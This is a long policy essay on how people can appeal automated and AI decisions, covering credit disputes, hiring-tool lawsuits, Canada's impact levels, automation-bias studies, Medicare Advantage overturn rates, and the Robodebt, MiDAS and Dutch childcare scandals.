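A fee discourages strong appeals as well as weak ones. Even if the organisation refunds it to people who win, as Texas does for rescored tests, a student with a 30% chance of success loses 70% of the fee on average, and she has to pay up front. Disputes under the Fair Credit Reporting Act are free, and a credit bureau can dismiss frivolous ones, which deals with weak cases without discouraging people who are short of money.

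Both the person appealing and the organisation need a deadline. Hanna's time to appeal should start when she receives the record, since until then she can't tell what went wrong. A credit bureau usually has 30 days to investigate a dispute and must delete any disputed information it cannot verify, so it has a reason not to delay. The Platform Work Directive gives platforms two weeks to reply, but it doesn't reverse the decision if they miss that deadline. A driver whose platform ignores her appeal stays suspended while she complains to an authority or a court.

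Whether a decision takes effect during an appeal can matter as much as the final result. An American employer that wants to reject someone because of a background report must first send him a copy. According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026), it must then wait a reasonable time before it acts. He may still get the job if he finds a mistake in that time, but if he finds it a month later, somebody else will have started work, even though he can still correct the report. The Platform Work Directive does not delay a suspension. Hanna's university could hold one place open for a few weeks, which would be a small burden compared with what she stands to lose.

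### What the reviewer sees and decides

If the lecturer who hears Hanna's appeal sees the mark of 60 first, it will probably influence his own mark. Her letter claiming that the essay deserves 72 could also influence him, but upwards. He should therefore mark the scan before reading her argument and the software's output. He will still know that the author has complained, so the university could mix in some essays from students who have not.

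He also needs to know whether to conduct a fresh review or only check for error. In a fresh review, which lawyers call de novo, he makes his own decision and gives the first one no weight. In a check for error, he asks only whether the first decision was defensible. If he thinks the essay is worth 66 but would accept any mark from 60 to 72, Hanna gets her place under a fresh review but stays rejected under a check for error. Appeal bodies usually defer to a first decision because whoever made it was an expert or had met the witnesses, but neither is a good reason to defer to a language model's mark.

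Human markers vary too, so a fresh review can raise a mark by chance. Suppose many lecturers' marks for the essay would average 62, with a standard deviation of 4. A single lecturer would give it 65 or more about 23% of the time, so some students would win places simply by appealing. Averaging two lecturers' marks reduces this chance to about 14%. Letting some students win places this way seems acceptable when the machine's marks are also partly luck, but it favours people who are willing to complain.

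The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a person has to identify the information she disputes, and the bureau loses if it can't verify it. The same approach would suit most automated decisions, because the organisation holds the records. Hanna should have to give a reason for doubting her mark, and the university should then have to show that its software read her handwriting correctly.

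The reviewer must be free to disagree with the system. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025) lists conditions from the European Data Protection Supervisor, including authority to override the system, access to the necessary information and no fear of repercussions. The Platform Work Directive goes further and protects reviewers from dismissal or discipline for doing this work. Reviewers also need enough time. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, calls for timely, meaningful and competent review, but someone who handles 200 appeals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

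Written reasons let the person see whether the reviewer addressed her argument, and they give a higher body something to check. A platform must respond specifically to the worker's points. If it has infringed her rights, it must correct the decision promptly or, if that is impossible, compensate her. The Fair Credit Reporting Act provides a weaker remedy, because a successful dispute corrects the file but does not require the bank or employer to decide again.

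If an organisation reviews its own decisions badly, people need a way to challenge those decisions outside it. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose credit report showed a growing debt even after her card issuer had credited back the late fees and interest. She says that three credit bureaus failed to investigate her disputes reasonably, and a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss her case. In January 2025 the US consumer finance regulator sued Experian over what it called sham investigations, alleging that the bureau accepted lenders' answers without question. A federal judge let part of that case go ahead in an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss*. If the allegations are true, Experian's process failed because nobody examined the evidence, even though appeals were free, had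 a deadline and put a burden on the company.

### Platform workers' rights on paper

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. According to *A window of opportunity at risk*, EU institutions expect the directive to protect more than 28 million people. But Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* described uncertainty before the deadline about how countries would implement it, and CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps to do so.

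A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline for passing that law usually can't use the directive itself to make a platform review her suspension. She may be able to claim compensation from the state for its failure to act, but that is a much slower and more expensive way to recover a week's wages. She still has her rights under the GDPR, which applies directly.

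### Disputing a hiring score

Most job applicants have nothing like the dispute process for credit reports. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are seeking that process through a class action against Eightfold AI, whose software helps large employers screen candidates. They filed *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* in a California court in January 2026, and the case later moved to federal court.

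Job applicants suing Eightfold allege that it gathers information about them from several sources and secretly scores their likelihood of success from 0 to 5, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that Eightfold also allegedly labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads their applications. The applicants say they never had a way to report inaccurate data. If these profiles legally count as consumer reports, employers would have to show applicants a copy before rejecting them, and Eightfold would have to investigate disputes.

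Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company argues it supplies software that employers use internally to analyse information applicants give them, and so is not a consumer reporting agency. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that the suit stretches decades-old laws to settle a question that belongs to legislators.

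Whether the act covers Eightfold depends largely on where the data come from. The act covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. If Eightfold only sorts the CVs an employer has received, it resembles the spreadsheet seller in the Workday case. If it adds facts it collected elsewhere, it looks much more like a credit bureau, and an applicant has the same need to check those facts. The age of the law is a weaker objection, because Congress wrote the act for companies that quietly compiled files on people.

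Winning would help applicants more if their profiles contain factual errors, such as wrong dates of employment, which they could prove and have corrected. It is much harder to say what would make a score of 2 out of 5 inaccurate, or for someone to prove that they aren't an introvert. The dispute process can correct the information used to make such judgments, but it doesn't have anyone review the judgments themselves.

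### Canada's impact levels

Canada sorts automated systems by risk before anyone uses them. A department answers 65 questions, worth up to 169 points in total, about the system's possible harms, such as how serious and reversible its decisions are. A score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III and anything higher at Level IV. Software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

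The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* also has 41 questions about safeguards, including audit trails and the recourse process. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for these questions, its risk score is reduced by 15%. For example, a benefits system that scores 90 out of 169 (53%) is at Level III, where a human must make each decision. The reduction brings its score down to 76.5 (45%), which is Level II, where this is no longer required. The reduction is defensible because good safeguards lower risk, but it means that some people lose a human decision-maker partly because the department has promised them a good appeal.

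At every impact level, the 2023 text of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to provide only the recourse that already exists, so a person's right to appeal depends on the law governing her particular benefit or permit. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes that recourse also be "timely, effective, and easy to access", and that departments record complaints and when staff override the software.

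The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers even software that only gives an official a score or filters CVs. Adding a human therefore does not take a system outside the directive, though it can take one outside Article 22 of the GDPR. But the directive excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which assesses everyone's taxes, and systems from before April 2020 that have not been significantly modified.

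### Whether reviewers correct the software

All of these schemes assume that a human will notice when the software is wrong. Recent experiments, including the Greek marking experiment, give good reasons to doubt this. People who screen job applicants seem to be at least as easily influenced as the teachers in that experiment.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Gueorguieva and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the AI favoured one race, they chose its candidates up to 90% of the time. The CVs were of similar quality, so participants had no obvious error to find and little reason to reject the advice. A reviewer may find it easier to reject an AI's advice in an appeal, because the person appealing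 can point to something specific.

In a study for the European Commission, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Despite their experience, the professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair.

Training reviewers may not be enough to stop them from accepting an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six cases with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Those who received wrong advice on three of the cases scored about 73% overall, compared with 85% for those who received only correct advice. The trial was small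 and tested medical diagnosis rather than the review of appeals, but a reviewer at a university or a bank is unlikely to know more about AI's mistakes than these doctors did.

Reviewers are also less likely to disagree with a decision when disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Many appeals have a similar imbalance, since a reviewer can uphold a decision by ticking a box but must write a justification to overturn it. Requiring equally detailed reasons for both would remove this incentive to uphold.

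Field evidence is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could read the allegations and the family's history themselves, which gave them a basis for disagreeing.

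In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and argued from earlier research that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. He thought the policies also make it easier for governments to adopt bad software, because a human is there to reassure the public and take the blame. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review the agency's case and approve or reject it.

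Crootof, Kaminski and Price reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that catching errors is only one of the jobs a human can do. A human may also give reasons, treat the person with respect or be someone to hold responsible. They want lawmakers to specify which job the human is there to do and provide what it requires. This is a fair point, but a policy whose stated purpose is to prevent mistakes still fails if the lecturer reviewing Hanna's appeal is courteous and approves a wrong mark.

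Green's critique also applies most strongly to people who monitor a stream of automated decisions, most of which are right. An appeal gives the reviewer one decision, a specific objection and often evidence that the software never had. If Hanna sends the scan with "causal" circled wherever the software read "casual", the reviewer doesn't need to be good at spotting AI errors. The experiments' findings apply more to appeals that say only "I deserved a higher mark".

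It helps somewhat if reviewers judge a case before seeing the software's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. Participants relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for instance by having them decide before the advice appeared, than when it gave them simple explanations. They liked these designs less, so an organisation that asks its reviewers which design they prefer may choose a less effective one.

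Deciding first can also make people stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. A university should therefore not ask the lecturer to reconsider his own mark after seeing the machine's. If the two marks differ enough to change the result, a second lecturer who has seen neither mark should mark the essay.

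The organisation can also test its reviewers by occasionally giving them cases with decisions it knows are wrong. If a university plants misreadings in the marking of 50 essays and a reviewer overturns only ten of the marks, his decisions to uphold marks are weak evidence that those marks are right.

### What overturn rates reveal

Organisations more often publish an overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that they change. The best-known current figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, America's health programme for those who are older or disabled. These plans often require doctors to get approval before the plan will pay for care. Some insurers use AI in this process, but the figures do not separate AI decisions from others, so they are evidence about appeals in general.

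In 2024, Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorization requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials and won at least partly in 80.7% of those appeals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Appeals therefore fully or partly overturned about 380,000 denials, and more than 3.6 million denials were never appealed.

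KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives figures from the US health department's inspector general on stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities. Multiplying the appeal rate by the overturn rate gives the share of all denials that plans reversed.

| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | All denials reversed |
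|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The overturn rate for appealed denials varies from 36% to 95% across the rows, but the share of all denials that plans reversed stays between 9% and 17%. Patients who were denied nursing facility care almost always won if they appealed, but 82% did not appeal. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concludes that plans initially refused some people necessary care and raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed.

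The overturn rate covers only the decisions that people chose to appeal, so it can't be treated as the error rate for all decisions. A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long patients need care, alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed and presents this as the software's error rate. UnitedHealth says that it does not use the software to make coverage decisions.

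Appeals data alone cannot show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. If every reversal in 2024 corrected a real mistake, at least 9.3% of all denials were wrong, and the figure would be almost 98% if all the unappealed ones were wrong too. An independent doctor who reviewed a random sample of 400 unappealed denials could estimate their error rate to within about five percentage points.

Even the lower figure is uncertain, because a reversal does not always correct a mistake. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that AHIP, which represents insurers, attributes some denials to missing documents. If a doctor sends the missing scan with the appeal, both the denial and the reversal may have been right. A plan may also reverse a denial to avoid a further appeal. When it upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer,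 and KFF notes that a loss there would hurt the plan's official quality rating.

Newer figures are consistent with that explanation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the denials appealed in 2025. Large insurers reversed 47% in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic independent review. The programmes differ in many other ways, and the 67% isn't comparable with the 80.7% for 2024 because it covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests. But if automatic review does make insurers take a second look, a high overturn rate may partly be a sign of a good appeals system.

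A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the first decisions were sound or that the reviewers agree with everything. Kaiser, an insurer that mostly runs its own hospitals, reversed 51% of appealed denials in 2024 and Centene reversed 95.5%, but those figures do not show which insurer treats patients better.

### Who appeals

Suppose an AI evaluator makes 5,000 wrong adverse decisions. If people appeal 10% of them and reviewers correct 70% of those, 350 are corrected and 4,650 stand. Perfect reviewers would correct 500 and still leave 4,500. Raising the appeal rate to 20% would help more, correcting 700 with the original reviewers. Preventing 15% of the errors would also help more, since 750 wrong decisions would never be made.

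In 2024, the share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. The people who appeal are often those with help. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites the owner of a chain of nursing homes who helped residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time". Winning one appeal does not prevent another denial. A nursing home has experienced staff and loses money if a resident leaves, so it has the means and a reason to help with repeated appeals, while an ill person at home with a confusing letter lacks that support.

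Property taxes show how an appeals system open to everyone can widen a gap that a model created. American officials usually value homes with statistical models, and owners can appeal. In *The Assessment Gap* (2022), Avenancio-León and Howard found that officials overvalued the homes of Black and Hispanic owners relative to their market prices. In the Chicago area, these owners were also less likely to appeal, less likely to win, and likely to get smaller reductions when they won.

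An organisation can make appeals easier by putting an appeal button in the notice, filling in the form from its own records and letting advisers file for many people. It can also send the most serious cases for review without waiting for anyone to complain.

### Whether people find a human fairer

Human review can help people accept a decision as well as make it more accurate. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people also ask whether those who decide have a right to do so, and that an accessible challenge, an impartial second look and a real remedy help them accept the decision. He draws on research showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they get reasons they can understand.

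Experiments do not show that people generally prefer human decision-makers. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Lee found that people thought software and human managers equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but thought software less fair at hiring and judging performance. For *In AI We Trust?* (2020), Araujo, Helberger and colleagues surveyed 958 Dutch adults, who often rated automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. The people in these studies were imagining decisions about somebody else or an unspecified case, and someone who has just lost her income may feel differently.

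In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge, but the gap shrank when the AI gave the parties a hearing and its decision was easier to interpret. Procedure therefore seems to explain part of the difference, and an AI judge that offers a hearing may seem about as fair as a human judge who doesn't. But organisations should not design appeals to maximise satisfaction, because a polite hearing could make people accept wrong decisions with less protest.

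### Software as the first reviewer

If human reviewers are scarce and often defer to the software, an organisation might have a second AI system read appeals first. It could answer in minutes, at any hour, and would not get tired. It could also check decisions that nobody has appealed. If it spotted 20% of the 5,000 wrong decisions and human reviewers corrected 70% of those, 700 would be fixed, twice as many as appeals corrected.

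The main objection is that the second system may repeat the first one's mistakes. Different models often made the same errors in the UK marking experiment, so a second model's agreement would only weakly support Hanna's 60. A second system is more useful for narrower questions, such as whether the text matches the scan or whether the university applied the published cut-off.

An extra stage can also lead people to give up. Suppose 100 people with good cases appeal, and human reviewers would correct 70 of them. If software reviews the appeals first, it grants 50 and refuses 50. If half of the people refused then give up, humans see the other 25 cases and correct about 18, so 68 people succeed, slightly fewer than without the software. If every refusal goes to a human automatically, up to 85 succeed. The real number would probably be lower, because the cases the software refuses are likely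 to be harder, but nobody would lose by giving up after the software's refusal.

The software should therefore be able to grant an appeal but not to refuse one. It will sometimes grant a bad appeal, which matters little for a refundable late fee but more for the last place on a course. European law already takes a similar approach to solely automated decisions, since a person who contests one under the GDPR can insist that a human take part. If Hanna's university used software to read and reject her appeal without involving anyone, she could still demand the human review she originally asked for.

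## How to correct everyone affected by the same fault

Suppose the lecturer who hears Hanna's appeal finds that the software read "causal" as "casual" throughout her essay, and raises her mark. The software also read several thousand other scripts, and students with similar handwriting probably lost marks too. Most of them won't appeal, and nothing in Hanna's case obliges the university to look for them. The university could lose every appeal and go on using the software. Waiting for appeals may even mean less work. If 1,000 students lost marks and 5% appeal, the university rereads 50 scripts instead of 1,000.

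Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands each kept using a faulty system for years. In each case the same fault affected large numbers of people, and individual appeals did not stop the system's use.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to find people who had been overpaid social security. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures often covered a longer period. The system spread that income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

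Averaging works for someone with a steady wage, but it can produce a false debt for someone who works only part of the year. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. His A$26,000 averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he was out of work. If his benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates a debt of A$5,850, even though he owes nothing.

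The government then asked him to explain the discrepancy. If he couldn't, perhaps because he no longer had his old payslips, the government treated its estimate as a debt and could take the money from his later benefits, tax refunds or bank account. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) pointed out that many recipients were ill-equipped to challenge a debt and had far less information than the government. He declared that debts based only on averaged tax data were invalid. By then the government had admitted that it had no proper legal basis for them. It had demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

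Many people who appealed had won. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme found 431 tribunal cases that rejected debts based on averaging and 114 that accepted them, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, first ruled the method unlawful in March 2017 and did so four more times that year. The department neither followed his rulings nor appealed against them, and the scheme continued for another 32 months. First-tier hearings were private and nobody published the decisions, so the next person with a debt couldn't cite them. An appeal would have made the cases public.

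The 431 cases amount to about one for every 1,000 people with a debt, so the tribunal could never have corrected the problem case by case. But it rejected averaging in 79% of the 545 decisions, which should have alarmed anyone tracking them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the royal commission's finding that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions.

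The scheme ended after the government conceded a case in the Federal Court in November 2019. In 2020 the government announced refunds of about A$721 million. A class action produced another A$112 million in 2021, but Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021) noted in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* that almost a third of the group received nothing. Murphy had seen little evidence that officials knew they were breaking the law. The royal commission then made thousands of new documents public, and two members of the group used them to seek an appeal against the settlement.

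In June 2026, Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved the government's agreement to pay up to A$548.5 million more. Most eligible people can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or have their losses individually assessed. The last payments should arrive by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, whereas the package of measures that included Robodebt was meant to save A$1.7 billion.

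### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. A federal appeals court set out the claimants' account in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit against the agency's contractors and staff. By that account, MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with employers' records, and sometimes spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did. When the figures didn't match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had deliberately given false information. If she didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS found that she had committed fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking.

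The agency that used MiDAS accused people of lying, not just of owing money as in Robodebt, and treated a failure to reply as proof. The penalty could be four times the benefit, plus interest, and the agency took it from wages and tax refunds.

Lawyers who helped unemployed people noticed that many of their clients faced the same accusation, and a group of claimants sued in 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year and later reviewed its old ones. Of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong, for a total of about 44,000 false accusations. The agency refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state settled a separate class action for $20 million. By then, some of the accused had gone bankrupt.

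### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks their claims later. From 2013, it used a risk model trained on past cases to choose which applications staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score, and that the staff who checked high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score.

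The authority then read the law strictly, with ruinous results. If a parent couldn't prove she had paid her full share of childcare costs, it demanded the whole year's allowance back. Someone who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €300 might have to repay all of it. The authority also treated whole groups of parents as suspects, and in one case stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency.

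Appeals failed here because the Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so even a parent with a good lawyer usually lost. The national ombudsman, journalists, two members of parliament and a persistent lawyer for some of the families brought the scandal to light. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. It promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Tens of thousands have since qualified, at a cost of billions of euros.

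Only the Dutch system used AI, if that means a model that learned from past cases. Robodebt did simple arithmetic, and MiDAS applied fixed rules. Even in the Netherlands, the model only chose whom to check, while officials and judges applied the rule that ruined people. This affects how easily a government can put things right. Australia could search its records for debts based on averaging. The Dutch authority can't find all its victims by searching for high risk scores, because some parents with high scores gave no cause for a demand and other parents faced one without the model having selected them. Parents have had to come forward, and officials have had to examine their cases individually.

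### Australia's unfinished reform

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear route to a review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the underlying rules. The Commission separately recommended a body with power to audit these systems.

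By December 2026 Australia had no such framework. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In mid-2026 the government made the Attorney-General responsible for developing a framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. In September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill to carry out both of the commission's recommendations. It would also create a public register of systems and let staff override automated decisions. Her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) says the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was working on its own safeguards. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists no progress since she introduced it.

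Meanwhile the government has been automating more decisions. Since November 2025 a computer tool has used information collected by human assessors to set funding levels for older people's care. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and got a lower level of support, and according to iTnews their assessors could not override the tool. The Senate has passed a bill that would let assessors do so, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported on it. The government's 2026 disability insurance bill would let computers make decisions that call for judgment. Santow and Sacher (2026) called it "baffling" that the bill did this with so few safeguards after Robodebt.

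People often can't tell which agencies use such systems. Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. From 10 December 2026, new privacy rules require organisations to describe significant automated decisions in their privacy policies (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). That should make the systems easier to find, but people won't learn from a privacy policy that a computer decided their own case, and the policy won't give them a way to appeal.

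### Ways to correct a whole group

The most useful reform would be a duty to search for other people affected by the same fault. Whenever a reviewer overturns a decision, the organisation should record what went wrong and check whether it could have affected anyone else. If so, the organisation should find those people and correct their results without waiting for them to appeal, as the company that scored Massachusetts's tests did. Hanna's university could search its transcripts for "casual" and compare each match with the scan.

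A fault inside a trained model is harder to trace because there is no word to search for. Suppose the university discovers that its model gives unfairly low marks to essays in note form. It could run all 5,000 essays through a corrected version and have people mark those whose result changes. If 300 results change, people read 300 essays instead of 5,000. If the model is a language model, the university should compare average marks over several runs. All of this requires the university to have kept the essays.

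Organisations have little reason to look for other people affected by a fault unless someone makes them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four Australian agencies and found that none had published a strategy for learning from lost appeals. It recommended that senior executives see the overturn rate and the main trends every quarter, and that agencies make better use of test cases. Agencies sometimes disagree with a tribunal, and they may be right. In October 2024 Australia's social services department said it would recalculate another kind of debt using its own reading of the law, although the tribunal had cast doubt on that method. Murphy's view of Robodebt suggests it would be fair to require an agency that disagrees to either follow the tribunal or appeal, so that a court can settle the question for everyone.

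The organisation can suspend the system or stop acting on its results while it investigates. The royal commission recommended that the benefits agency generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, but this protects only people who object. Suppose an agency collects €1 million a month and suspects that 30% of it is not owed. Pausing all collection for three months would spare people €900,000 in wrongful payments and delay €2.1 million in valid ones, most of which the agency could collect later. If the organisation does not act on its own, a data protection authority can order it under the GDPR to stop processing people's data.

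Class actions let people share the cost of a lawyer and the evidence. They suit rules like averaging, where one legal question decides thousands of cases. But the first Robodebt settlement came before the most important evidence. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026 for people to register to claim under the second, though Beach later admitted people who registered by mid-May. Lawyers, administrators and the company that financed the case may receive up to A$108.5 million, about a fifth of the total. A government that refunds people directly from its own records avoids most of that expense and also reaches people who never open the letter.

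An association can also complain for a group, as the French human rights organisation did for Uber's drivers. The GDPR allows this when people authorise it, and lets member states permit complaints without authorisation. Complaints without authorisation could help job applicants who don't know that software rejected them. But as Uber's drivers found, a regulator's fine doesn't compensate the people affected.

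### New York's audits of hiring tools

Regulators can also inspect systems before anyone complains. New York City tried a cheaper version in which employers pay for the inspection. In July 2023 it began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates at least ten business days before it uses the tool.

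The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, women have an impact ratio of 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anyone suing for discrimination could use that ratio as evidence.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that students checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without a published audit didn't necessarily break the law. Some don't use such tools, and others can decide that the law doesn't cover theirs because a recruiter makes the final choice. An outsider can't tell these employers from the ones that are ignoring the law.

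The city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law, has had the same difficulty. New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed its work in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one. In a statement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), he said the department struggled most when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. He said it also handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations itself. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the department has agreed to adopt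 most of his recommendations.

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but these audits test for only one kind of fault. Suppose a hiring tool can't read CVs with two columns and rejects 500 good candidates because of it. If those candidates are spread evenly across sexes and ethnic groups, every impact ratio stays the same. The law also doesn't require an auditor to test for bias by age or disability, which Derek Mobley alleges against Workday. And when an audit reveals a problem, the employer doesn't have to reconsider anyone it has already rejected. An audit law meant to help those people would require the employer to rerun their applications.

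### Europe's joint inspection of recruitment

European data protection authorities plan to examine automated decisions in recruitment together in 2027. *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*, published by the European Data Protection Board on 11 November 2026, announces this as the Board's sixth coordinated enforcement action. National authorities will examine candidate screening tools, including those that use AI, and check whether employers respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access to personal data.

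This suits recruitment well, because an authority that inspects 20 employers using the same product could notice a fault that no single employer would see. Authorities can also demand records that a rejected applicant doesn't know exist. But each authority decides whether to join, and in the Board's earlier joint actions many authorities mainly sent questionnaires. The focus on solely automated decisions may also leave out employers whose recruiters glance at the software's ranking, unless inspectors check how long the recruiters spent on it and how often they disagreed with it. Like New York's audits, the inspections will lead to new decisions for rejected applicants only if an authority orders new decisions.

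### When the places have gone

The main objection to group correction is that people need decisions to be final. After a decision, students move to another city, employers fill their vacancies, and agencies spend the money. If an organisation had to reopen its past decisions whenever it found a fault, nobody could rely on a result. Houston's school district resisted correcting one teacher's score partly because recalculating it might have changed every other teacher's.

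This objection is weak when the organisation only owes people money. Before Beach set aside the 2021 Robodebt settlement, he considered whether both sides agreed and whether setting it aside would harm anybody else. Nobody else would be harmed, because the government had agreed to let people keep what they had already received. Houston's reason is also weak, because if a correct calculation would change other teachers' scores, those scores were wrong too.

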